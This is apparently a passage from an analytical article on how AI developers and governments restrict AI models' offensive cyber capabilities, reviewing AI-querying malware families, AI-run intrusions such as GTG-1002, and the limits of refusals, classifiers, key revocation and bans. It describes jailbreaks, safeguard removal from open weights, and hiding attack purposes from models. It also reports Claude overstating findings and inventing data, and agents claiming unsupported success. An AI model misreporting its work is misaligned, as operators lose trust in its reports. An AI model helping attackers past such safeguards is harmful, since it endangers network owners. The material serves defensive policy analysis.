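# Technical restrictions on offensive AI capabilities as a defence against AI-enabled malware

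## How AI enters malware, and where it can be restricted

Malware is software that damages a computer, steals from it or gives an outsider control of it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write working code on request, and attackers have begun to use them. AI-enabled malware is malware that a language model helped to write, or that queries a language model while it runs.

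The companies that develop AI models, and lately some governments, try to keep the models from helping attackers. They train models to refuse harmful requests, block suspicious requests automatically, reserve the strongest models for vetted users, or cut off access. These restrictions act earlier than ordinary cyber defences such as security updates, which protect the victim's computer. They limit a tool the attacker wants to use, so their value depends a good deal on whether the attacker can find an equally good one elsewhere.

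Little AI-enabled malware was known in the summer of 2026. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, examined 405 samples with some link to AI and found only 12 on computers protected by the security company Palo Alto Networks. The rest, about 97%, were found only on isolated test machines and on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. The data come from Palo Alto Networks, which sells the products that, by McBroom's account, blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. The count would also have missed code that a model wrote without leaving a recognisable trace.

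### Three uses of AI in attacks

In the simplest case, a person has a model write or improve malware, then uses the result like any other program. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes malware linked to Russia and aimed at Ukrainian organisations. Its makers had padded it with harmless AI-written code, apparently to hide the harmful part. Models can also help test malware. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists a June 2026 case in which an attacker used several AI systems to test malicious code against different security products. Cutting off access to the model does not affect malware that is already finished.

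Malware running on a victim's machine can also query an AI model and act on the answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported the first use of such malware in active operations, where it changed its behaviour while running. This malware needs a model that will answer its queries. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can see the queries and shut the account sending them.

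Most recently, AI agents have carried out steps of the intrusion themselves. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack that Google's analysts believe was the first without a human at any stage. The hackers' system looked for vulnerabilities (flaws that weaken software's security), then wrote and ran exploits, the code that uses those flaws. It combined frontier models, the most capable ones available, with models on the hackers' own machines. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, a weekly note by the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described much of this activity as "low sophistication but high volume". An agent usually works from the attacker's server and may leave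 no AI program on the victim's machine, so a count of malware samples such as McBroom's is a poor measure of how common these intrusions are.

### One request from two people

A programmer who wants to fix vulnerabilities in a company's payment system might give a model the source code and ask it to find them. An intruder who has stolen the code can send the same file and the same request, then use the answer to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses nearly the same example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", in which the word "my" doesn't establish who is making the request.

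These skills are dual use, meaning they help both defenders and attackers. Some requests are clearly malicious, and OpenAI, for instance, trains its models to refuse help with stealing passwords. But many security requests are ambiguous, because a programmer and an intruder could send the same one. A rule based only on the request must either allow both or refuse both. Checking who is asking adds information that the text lacks, though it takes honest users' time and requires them to give up some privacy.

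### Where a restriction can act

How well a restriction holds depends on where the model runs. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses, so the developer can monitor its use and cut off access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, which are the numerical parameters set during training.

The earliest control is the choice of training data. Only the developer can exercise it, by leaving out material about attacking computers. Every copy of the model, including downloaded ones, then has the same gap. However, anyone with the weights can train the model further on the missing material, and users can supply some of the knowledge in their requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experiment with giving a model a reference collection drawn from more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases.

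The next restriction is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. The refusals also sit in the weights. Users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal one unblocks a whole class. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The developer of a closed model can retrain it when a jailbreak is discovered. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, explains that users of open-weight models can often train the refusals away easily. AISI's testers found that safeguards barely hindered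 their work with two recent open-weight models.

A classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that reads requests and answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. The provider runs it on its own servers and can tighten, loosen or remove it at any time. Because the ratings are uncertain, the provider usually sets a safety margin, blocking some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wide margin hinders defenders, and OpenAI warned security professionals that its safeguards might interrupt their work while it adjusted them. Developers often combine refusal training with filters on both requests and answers, so that an attacker has several barriers to pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes progress with such layering but notes that attackers still succeed at a high rate. A classifier offers no protection once the weights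 are public, because people who run their own copy of the model have no reason to run the classifier with it.

Providers also decide who may hold an account and what each account may do. In a verified-access programme, a provider gives fuller cyber capability to users whose identity and work it has checked. It can withdraw that access and close any account it catches in misuse. The weakness is in the checks, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers obtaining anonymous access through automated registration and middleware (software that sits between the user and the model), and repeatedly replacing their accounts.

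A developer that publishes a model's weights loses all of the controls on live use. Publication lets a hospital or a bank run the model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change. But AISI says that releasing a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", since people can strip out safeguards and pass on copies.

Withdrawing attack software after its release may achieve little. ARTEX is tooling, meaning software that turns a model's answers into actions, in this case attempts to break into networks. Its developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October 2026, and an English translation appeared the same day. The Hacker News (2026) reports in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* that researchers found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the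 removal. The count includes some panels twice and many that belong to security researchers. The removal did not stop the spread, but it is unclear whether it contributed to it, since interest in the tool might have grown anyway.

Finally, a government can forbid a company to offer a model, limit which customers it may serve, or order it to cut off access. The government depends on the company to carry out these restrictions, usually by closing accounts or switching off a service, and can lift them later. It has no comparable control over weights that people have already downloaded, especially outside its jurisdiction.

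### How testers measure cyber skill

Developers and governments need to measure a model's hacking skill before they can decide how tightly to restrict it. The older method uses a game called capture the flag, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that a computer can mark the answer by checking the string, but that the puzzles usually involve a handful of machines that can all connect to one another, and rarely include the monitoring that a real intruder would have to avoid.

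AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, to test how well a model can carry out a whole attack. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines spread over four subnets (separate sections of the network). The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must explore it, steal login details, move from machine to machine and extract sensitive data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which lets testers score partial progress. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

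AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps across ten runs, each with up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes). Models kept getting further as testers allowed them more tokens. A score therefore depends on the token budget and tools as well as the model, and an attacker with more money might get further with the same model.

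"The Last Ones" lacks defences that most real companies of its size would want. It has no active defenders, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. The range therefore does not test the ability to escape monitoring, which Ghanem had named as probably the first thing to check. The designers also built in a path to the goal, so a model that searches well enough will find one. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

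Later tests have reduced that doubt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what a model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them.

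### Preventing misuse and delaying it

A developer may restrict a model to prevent misuse altogether or to delay it while defenders prepare. Prevention is the stricter standard, because it fails if even one capable attacker gets through. Few developers promise that much. OpenAI, for example, writes in *Request Daybreak Access*, the page where security professionals apply for its less restricted models, that its identity checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

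Delay is a more modest aim. It depends on the lag between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model of equal cyber skill. In 2026 AISI put this lag at four to seven months, and it treats the lag as preparation time for defenders who can already use the stronger closed models. The lag helps only if defenders find vulnerabilities, write patches and get people to install them. Installation tends to be slow, and attackers can study a patch to learn what was wrong. Otto reports that after the developers of the programming language PHP patched two vulnerabilities in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, though most did not work.

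How much a restriction achieves also depends on the attacker. Researchers use the term capability gain, or uplift, for what a model lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. For novices, uplift seems to have risen sharply within a year. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had earlier given people chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to solve capture-the-flag challenges, and found no statistically significant gain. When they gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers ran the agent themselves rather than testing novices with it, but their prompts needed no real cyber knowledge, so the inference about novices is a fair one. Nobody was defending the targets. Refusals and account checks probably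 hinder novices most, because novices depend most on products that are easy to install.

A criminal group has money, some expertise and ways to replace the accounts it loses. Google Threat Intelligence Group caught one such group preparing a mass attack with an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability, and had high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the vulnerability. Closing accounts makes such a group's work more expensive but doesn't necessarily end it.

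States already have specialists, so AI may help them mostly by increasing the volume of work they can do. The same Google analysts observed a North Korean group sending thousands of repetitive prompts to study known vulnerabilities and test exploits. The analysts thought the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. A provider can close such accounts when it finds them. However, a state can avoid the provider's classifiers, monitoring and account checks by running an open-weight model on its own computers, although that model will be some months behind in cyber skill.

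## Malware that queries a language model while it runs

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described four malware families (groups of programs built from much the same code) that query a language model after reaching a victim's computer. Attackers had already used PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, while PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK were still experimental. The four relied on models run by different parties, which largely determined who could have switched them off.

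### Three families and their models

PROMPTFLUX called Google's Gemini model, which runs on Google's servers. The malware's author wanted Gemini to keep altering the code so that security products would not recognise it. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here*, Google found the malware while searching files on VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini. The author was uploading new versions there, probably to see whether antivirus products would detect them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that some features were unfinished and that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. The analysts didn't link it to a known group, though the file names suggested that the author was after money.

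PROMPTSTEAL was more mature. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine, whose computer emergency response team reported it under the name LAMEHUG. The malware collects documents and information about the infected computer, using commands it requests from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It sends these requests through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models and answers queries to them, so APT28 did not run the model itself. The malware probably used stolen access tokens to query the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers this the first live use of malware that queries a language model, and found from later samples that APT28 was still developing PROMPTSTEAL.

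QUIETVAULT steals login tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services where programmers store and share code. It also looks for AI tools the victim has already installed and uses them to search the computer for other secrets. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw it in real operations but named no model, since the malware uses whatever tools it finds. In most cases the tool's supplier would presumably run the model, under the victim's account. The malware doesn't need AI to steal the GitHub and NPM tokens, so the model only adds to what the attacker takes.

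### PROMPTLOCK, a university prototype

ESET, a Slovak security company, announced PROMPTLOCK in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, meaning malware that locks or steals files and demands payment for them. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal and already considered it a proof of concept. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned two days later that New York University researchers had built it to study the threat. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing.

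*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype and its tests. The researchers used two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, and ran both on their own server. They did so partly because cloud providers block requests related to ransomware and may revoke the keys or suspend the accounts of people who send them, and partly because any attacker with ordinary hardware could download the same models. OpenAI could not switch off the researchers' copies.

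The team tested the prototype on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. For each machine, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files and hid ten sensitive files in each set. The larger model identified 69% of the sensitive files on average, and the smaller one 63%. The larger model then often refused to extract the files' contents, completing that step in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the machine. The smaller model completed it in at least 90%. Refusal training therefore had some effect even though no provider was monitoring the models' use, but an attacker could have avoided most of the refusals by choosing the smaller model and accepting slightly lower accuracy.

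The models also wrote working code to encrypt files in 85% of runs, and Raz and colleagues used no jailbreaks. But the tests began with the malware already on the machine and did not cover spreading to other computers or avoiding security software. They are therefore better evidence about what a model can do after a break-in than about a complete ransomware attack.

### Who can cut off the model

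| Family | Model | Who ran the model | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Google | Google |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (open-weight) | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| QUIETVAULT | Whichever model the victim's AI tools used | Usually the tools' supplier | The supplier, by suspending the victim's access |
| PROMPTLOCK | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | The researchers | The researchers |

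A company that hosts a model normally requires each query to include a key, a string of characters that identifies the account. Malware that queries the model therefore has to carry a key or obtain one. If defenders find a copy of the malware and read its key, the provider can revoke that key. Every copy that relies on it then immediately loses access to the model, without anyone having to reach the infected computers. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that built-in keys leave the malware fragile if the provider revokes them.

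The keys also help defenders find the malware. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes how the security company's researchers searched a year of VirusTotal uploads. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys, and identified a previously unknown program, MalTerminal, that may be the earliest malware of this type. Security Affairs notes that most of the files were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake. A provider that revoked every exposed key would therefore mostly interrupt honest customers, though they would need new keys anyway because strangers could read the old ones.

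Google both discovered PROMPTFLUX and provided Gemini, the model it queried. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the company disabled the assets associated with the malware, then used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini's refusals. This is the clearest case of a provider cutting off such malware, but it was also an easy one, because Google needed no one else's cooperation and the malware had no known victims.

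Google couldn't do the same to PROMPTSTEAL, because the tokens belonged to accounts at Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have had to identify and cancel them, and if APT28 had stolen them, as Google suspected, each cancellation would also have affected a legitimate user. Google Threat Intelligence Group's account of PROMPTSTEAL does not mention Hugging Face doing this. Alibaba had made the model but did not control access to it on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have stopped serving the model to everyone, including legitimate users. APT28 could then have queried a different model or downloaded this one.

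Billy Leonard, a technical lead at Google Threat Intelligence Group, raised the second possibility with Axios. Google can add safeguards to Gemini, Leonard said, but when hackers download open models, "are they able to turn down the guardrails?" AISI's finding that users can often train refusals away suggests that they are. PROMPTSTEAL, however, still depended on a hosted copy of a model, which someone else could withdraw.

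QUIETVAULT's queries would come from the victims' own tools and accounts, so providers may have no attacker's account to close. A provider could stop the search by suspending a victim's access, but this would not affect the malware on other victims' computers. Training the tool to refuse to search for secrets might do more, but programmers sometimes ask for the same search to check that they haven't left passwords in their code.

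When the attacker runs the model, no provider can cut off access, but the malware still has to communicate with the model. Raz and colleagues assumed that the victim's computer could connect to it over the internet, but a company can block connections to unfamiliar servers. Investigators can also ask the attacker's hosting company to shut the server down, as they do with other malware. The attacker could avoid the connection by putting the model on the victim's machine, but even the smaller of the two models takes up about 14 gigabytes, so it would be hard to hide and probably slow to run on an ordinary office computer.

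### What querying a model adds

Google Threat Intelligence Group called this use of AI "still nascent" but a significant step towards more autonomous malware. Leonard told Axios that it wasn't a case of "the sky is falling". Incident responders, whom companies call in after a break-in, also told Axios that most attackers do serious damage without AI and still rely overwhelmingly on common methods such as deceptive emails and stolen passwords.

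The model may also have added little to PROMPTSTEAL. Collecting documents and system information is routine work for malware, and a group as experienced as APT28 could have written the commands in advance. Querying a model instead made the malware depend on a working token, an internet connection and a usable answer. The queries could also have alerted a defender who noticed an office computer contacting Hugging Face for no obvious reason.

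Antivirus products often recognise malware by comparing it with samples that analysts have already seen. SentinelOne warns that this fails when a model writes new code on each computer. Raz and colleagues make the same argument, and add that ransomware of this kind could tailor its demands to the files it finds. But the instructions to the model and the key often remain in the program, where analysts can search for them. Ransomware also still has to read and overwrite many files, and security software can watch for that. Raz and colleagues recorded their prototype's disk and network activity to help others build such defences.

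In *The Closed Quorum*, Fetterman (2026) makes a stronger case for concern, arguing that AI can take over a whole phase of an attack from the person running it. Fetterman works for Talos, the security research group of the US company Cisco. A model can keep choosing actions overnight on many machines, whereas a human operator gets tired and can attend to only so many victims. Ordinary malware can also run unattended, but it follows instructions that someone wrote beforehand. A model could help most when the malware meets something its author did not expect, but only if the model's choices are good enough to justify depending on it.

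### New families in 2026

By February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had examined HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to write part of its code. The analysts thought that one person or a small group had made it and was still testing the idea. They also thought its requests would seem harmless to anyone who didn't know what the code was for, which is another case of the dual-use problem. Revocation has an advantage over refusal training and classifiers in such cases, because a provider that learns of the malware can close the account even if its requests look harmless. The analysts had seen no AI technique in malware that fundamentally changed the threat.

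The February findings also suggest that criminals still depended heavily on commercial models. The Xanthorox toolkit was advertised as a custom AI that ran on its own servers and could write malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered that it actually used several commercial products, including Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts and projects it identified. The analysts concluded that attackers were struggling to develop their own models. However, attackers can instead download open-weight models, which now trail closed ones in cyber skill by only months.

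Attackers who stay with commercial models can replace revoked keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a thriving black market in keys stolen from users of poorly secured AI tools, with the rightful owners paying for the queries. Revocation still interrupts the malware and forces the attacker to buy or steal another key. How much this hinders the attacker depends on how easily they can get the new key to computers that are already infected.

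PROMPTSPY, first identified by ESET, is an Android backdoor, meaning malware that gives an outsider continuing access to a phone. It uses Gemini to interpret what is on the screen and decide where to tap or swipe. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the operators could send a new Gemini key to infected phones without reinstalling the malware, which it took as a sign that the developers had expected defenders to cut them off. Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in its Play store. Revoking one key would have stopped the queries only until the operators sent another, so Google would have to keep finding their accounts or block the malware on the phones. Android's built-in protection already blocks known versions.

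CLOSEDQUORUM, which Fetterman described in September 2026, is a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It can query up to four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, about what to do next, and it acts on the most common answer. Google could revoke the key for its own model, but cutting off all four would take the cooperation of companies in China, France and the United States. If even one of them was slow to respond, the malware could presumably carry on with that company's model.

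Fetterman had no confirmation that anyone had deployed CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim. The publicly distributed copy contained placeholders instead of working keys, so Talos could study the design but did not see the whole system operate. Talos connected the developer to posts on criminal forums about trading in stolen payment cards, which makes an academic origin like PROMPTLOCK's less likely.

None of these 2026 reports describes a large outbreak of malware that queries a model. The number of families has grown and their makers have begun to plan for revoked keys, but two of the three new families have no confirmed victims, and Google's account of PROMPTSPY does not give the number of phones infected. McBroom's survey of AI-linked malware also suggests that there has been no large outbreak.

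That evidence is biased, because several of these programs were discovered when their own makers uploaded them to VirusTotal. Researchers probably see many experiments there and fewer of the tools that careful attackers keep private. Searches for keys would also miss malware whose operators run their own model. Talos has released a free tool that looks for a wider range of traces, including software for running a model locally as well as the keys and addresses of commercial providers (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*).

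## Intrusions run through ordinary accounts

Attackers can open an ordinary account with a commercial AI service and direct an AI agent against a victim's network from their own computers, without putting a model's key inside malware. The provider can close the account, but it first has to distinguish the attacker from many honest customers, including security testers whom companies pay to break into their networks.

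### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

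The group had built software that ran several copies of Claude Code at once and connected them to security-testing tools, most of which anyone can download. The operators hid their purpose from the model. Claude explored the targets' networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, number and pattern of the requests. At the peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. The percentage is a rough guide, because Anthropic does not explain what it counted as a unit of work. It also does not measure influence on the outcome, since an operator who picks a target in a minute may affect the result more than a model that scans networks for hours.

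People made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into the network, and decided what data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that there were perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. One person could presumably supervise several such intrusions at once.

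Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A year later, Google's analysts reported an attack with no human involved at any stage, so the obstacle may not have lasted long.

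The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company traced the extent of the campaign, closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Closing the accounts could not remove GTG-1002 from networks it had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its network access to other teams, who may not have needed Claude to continue.

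### Two incidents in the GAO assessment

In its November 2026 assessment, GAO drew on industry reporting for two recent incidents. In both, the company that first reported the attack was not the provider of the AI models involved.

The earlier incident involved a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into what GAO calls "several devices". The original account, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, reports break-ins to more than 600 devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The devices were FortiGate firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving an organisation's network. The attacker, a Russian-speaking person or small group probably after money, got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with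 weak passwords and no second login check, and exploited no vulnerability in the firewalls.

Amazon's analysts found a server where the attacker had left attack plans, victims' details and source code for anyone to read. It held so many AI-written programs that the analysts would normally have suspected a well-funded development team. But the attacker's notes recorded repeated failures. When a target had installed its security updates or closed the relevant connections, the attacker usually could not adapt and moved on to an easier one. AI let this person reach many more victims but did not give them the skill to break into a well-defended network.

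*Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, from the security company Sophos, describes the June 2026 incident, the malware-testing case mentioned earlier. In the attacker's laboratory, AI agents developed malicious programs and tested them against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. One agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, ran the core operations and set rules for the others. Sophos stresses that people still drove the work and reviewed the results between rounds. The agents eventually reported success in almost every test, but the laboratory's records did not clearly support this, and Sophos could not explain why.

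Sophos discovered the laboratory when an unfamiliar computer registered under a customer's account, apparently one of the attacker's own machines, set off alerts. The company linked the project to known ransomware attacks and data theft, so it was probably more than an experiment. Sophos does not report whether Anthropic had noticed the account using Claude.

### Logs, patterns and bans

A provider can find attackers after the event only if it keeps logs of the requests it received and the answers its models gave. Investigators can then look for patterns across many conversations, which can reveal attackers whose individual requests would get past a classifier that blocks in real time. A request to list the computers on a network is routine for an administrator, but thousands of similar requests, sent at several per second and aimed at unrelated banks and ministries, are much harder to explain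 innocently.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, having identified them through automated safeguards and human investigation. Its analysts summarised each account's activity and compared the results. They concluded that how well attackers organised the AI's work, rather than their technical skill, now separated the most dangerous from the rest. Anthropic updated its classifiers and other detectors to look for signs of this organisation. Each ban can therefore make the next attacker easier to catch, even if the banned user soon opens another account.

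Providers also pass on indicators (traces such as email addresses, network addresses and file fingerprints) that other companies can look for in their own records. OpenAI (2025) banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already known to the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages (deceptive emails meant to steal passwords or install malware). The shared address connects the account to the emails, even though an AI provider would see only the account and a security company only the emails.

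Indicators go out of date when attackers change addresses, and they can also point to innocent people. AWS published two network addresses from the firewall campaign but warned that searching for the attacker's tools would help little, because professional security testers also use them. It advised companies to watch instead for unusual behaviour, such as logins that do not fit a user's habits. An AI provider that banned everyone whose requests involved such tools would cut off many defenders. Logging also reduces honest customers' privacy, because the provider has to keep and sometimes read their requests, which may describe weaknesses in their own networks.

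Several experts told GAO that insufficient data sharing was a key challenge, and GAO lists better sharing of threat information among its 16 policy options. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that the US National Academies made a similar call in June 2026.

### Why a ban often comes late

An attacker has to do a certain amount before a pattern becomes visible. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic started its investigation. Anthropic might have acted sooner with a lower threshold for suspicion, but it would then have suspended more honest security testers, unless identity checks had already shown who they were.

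AI providers also have less and less time to ban an attacker's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Some involve suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment to keep it private. In one intrusion, an attacker used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, at an enterprise software company, bulk data theft began within hours of the break-in. A ten-day investigation, like the one into GTG-1002, would end long after such a theft.

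Monitoring can still prevent harm if it catches an attacker during preparation. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the 832 bans, reports that 67.3% of the accounts were used to make offensive tools such as malware, the most common misuse. That work usually comes before an attack, although some of these users may have been making tools for attacks already under way. Google believes it may have prevented the criminal group's mass attack mentioned earlier by discovering the exploit first. A ban in the middle of a campaign may also protect the remaining targets, but nobody knows how many more of the 30 organisations GTG-1002 would have entered.

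### Attackers with several providers

The firewall attacker used at least two commercial AI providers. One model wrote most of the tools and attack plans, and the attacker asked another for help moving further into particular networks. The scanning and logins ran from the attacker's own servers. Neither provider could have seen the whole campaign in its logs. Amazon could reconstruct it only because the attacker had left the files publicly accessible.

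Even a small part of the work can be revealing, though. In one case the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more of its computers. A provider that noticed this request would have had good reason to investigate, even if it knew nothing about the other 600 devices. Spreading the work across providers hides an attack better when each provider receives only requests that look harmless.

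This behaviour seems to be common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that more of the attackers OpenAI was catching appeared to use several models. The February 2026 report of the same title adds that they may use different models at different points in their work. Providers could combine their evidence, but only if something connected the accounts, such as a shared email or network address.

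With stolen keys, the connection is even harder to make, because the requests appear to come from the keys' legitimate owners. In Anthropic's September cases, one ShinyHunters attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with those of their owners. The attackers took these keys from customers, not from Anthropic, so companies can help by guarding their AI keys as carefully as their passwords.

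### Wider use in 2026

Anthropic reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Some attackers downloaded publicly available software that coordinates AI agents in much the same way, so they no longer had to build their own.

The hacktivist shows how much one person can now attempt. This attacker worked alone against European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers, kept a list of 42 targets, and gained internal access to at least 14. A group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-10007, made up of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and had AI agents search for unknown vulnerabilities around the clock. One of their automated searches produced more than a dozen possible vulnerabilities in a month.

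State groups have also extended the method. Anthropic links a group it calls GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that security researchers associate with the Russian state. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. The laboratory that Sophos found served a similar purpose, but GTG-20006 used the rebuilt programs in live espionage. Anthropic's analysts think such a group could, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders develop them.

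The attacks were still of familiar kinds, relying on stolen passwords, deceptive emails, exposed services and outdated software. Sophos (2026) likewise found that AI was speeding up known kinds of attack and saw only limited evidence of entirely new ones. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results. A person directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions in Anthropic's September cases, so a high degree of autonomy does not by itself make an attack more harmful. It does allow the same number of people to attack more victims.

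### What providers' reports cannot show

Much of the public evidence about these attacks comes from the companies that sell the models, and they decide which cases to publish. A striking case advertises the model's ability and the company's vigilance, but admitting that it failed to notice an attack would embarrass the company. Anthropic used the GTG-1002 case to argue that security teams should adopt AI for defence, which is a service it offers. That is no reason to reject its account, but outsiders had little to check it against, because the public report named no victims and listed no network addresses or file fingerprints. Anthropic had shared information privately with the authorities and affected organisations. Its September 2026 cases are easier to check, because it published indicators for several of the groups.

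Anthropic also selected those cases as the most notable and novel, and acknowledges that they "aren't typical misuse". They show what some attackers managed to do with Claude, but not how often attackers try or how often they succeed.

The count of 832 banned accounts has a different weakness, because it includes only users whom Anthropic caught. A higher number next year could mean more attackers or better detection. The count also probably over-represents careless attackers. Outside investigations have the same bias. Amazon relied on an unprotected server and Sophos on a computer that set off its alerts, both of which a more careful attacker might have avoided.

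Each provider also sees only how its own models are used. Anthropic acknowledges this but suggests that the GTG-1002 case probably reflects how attackers use leading models in general. Reports from OpenAI and Google make that plausible, but they describe only the attackers those companies detected. An attacker who used a downloaded model throughout would not appear in any of these reports.

None of these companies reports how many attackers it deterred. Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves almost the same trace as someone who moves to another model, and someone who never opens an account for fear of detection leaves no trace. For example, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. The safeguards on those models may have discouraged attackers, or attackers may have found the older Claude models good enough. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.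 It cannot settle the question from its own logs, because they do not show what attackers did elsewhere.

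## Differential access and OpenAI's programme for verified defenders

Banning an attacker's account does not help defenders whose legitimate requests the provider refuses. In June 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published Asymmetry by Design, which recommends differential access as a way to deal with both groups. Under this approach, developers decide who may use a model's cyber capabilities, and how fully, so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. OpenAI's verified-access programme, which started in February 2026, works on much the same principle.

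### The case for differential access

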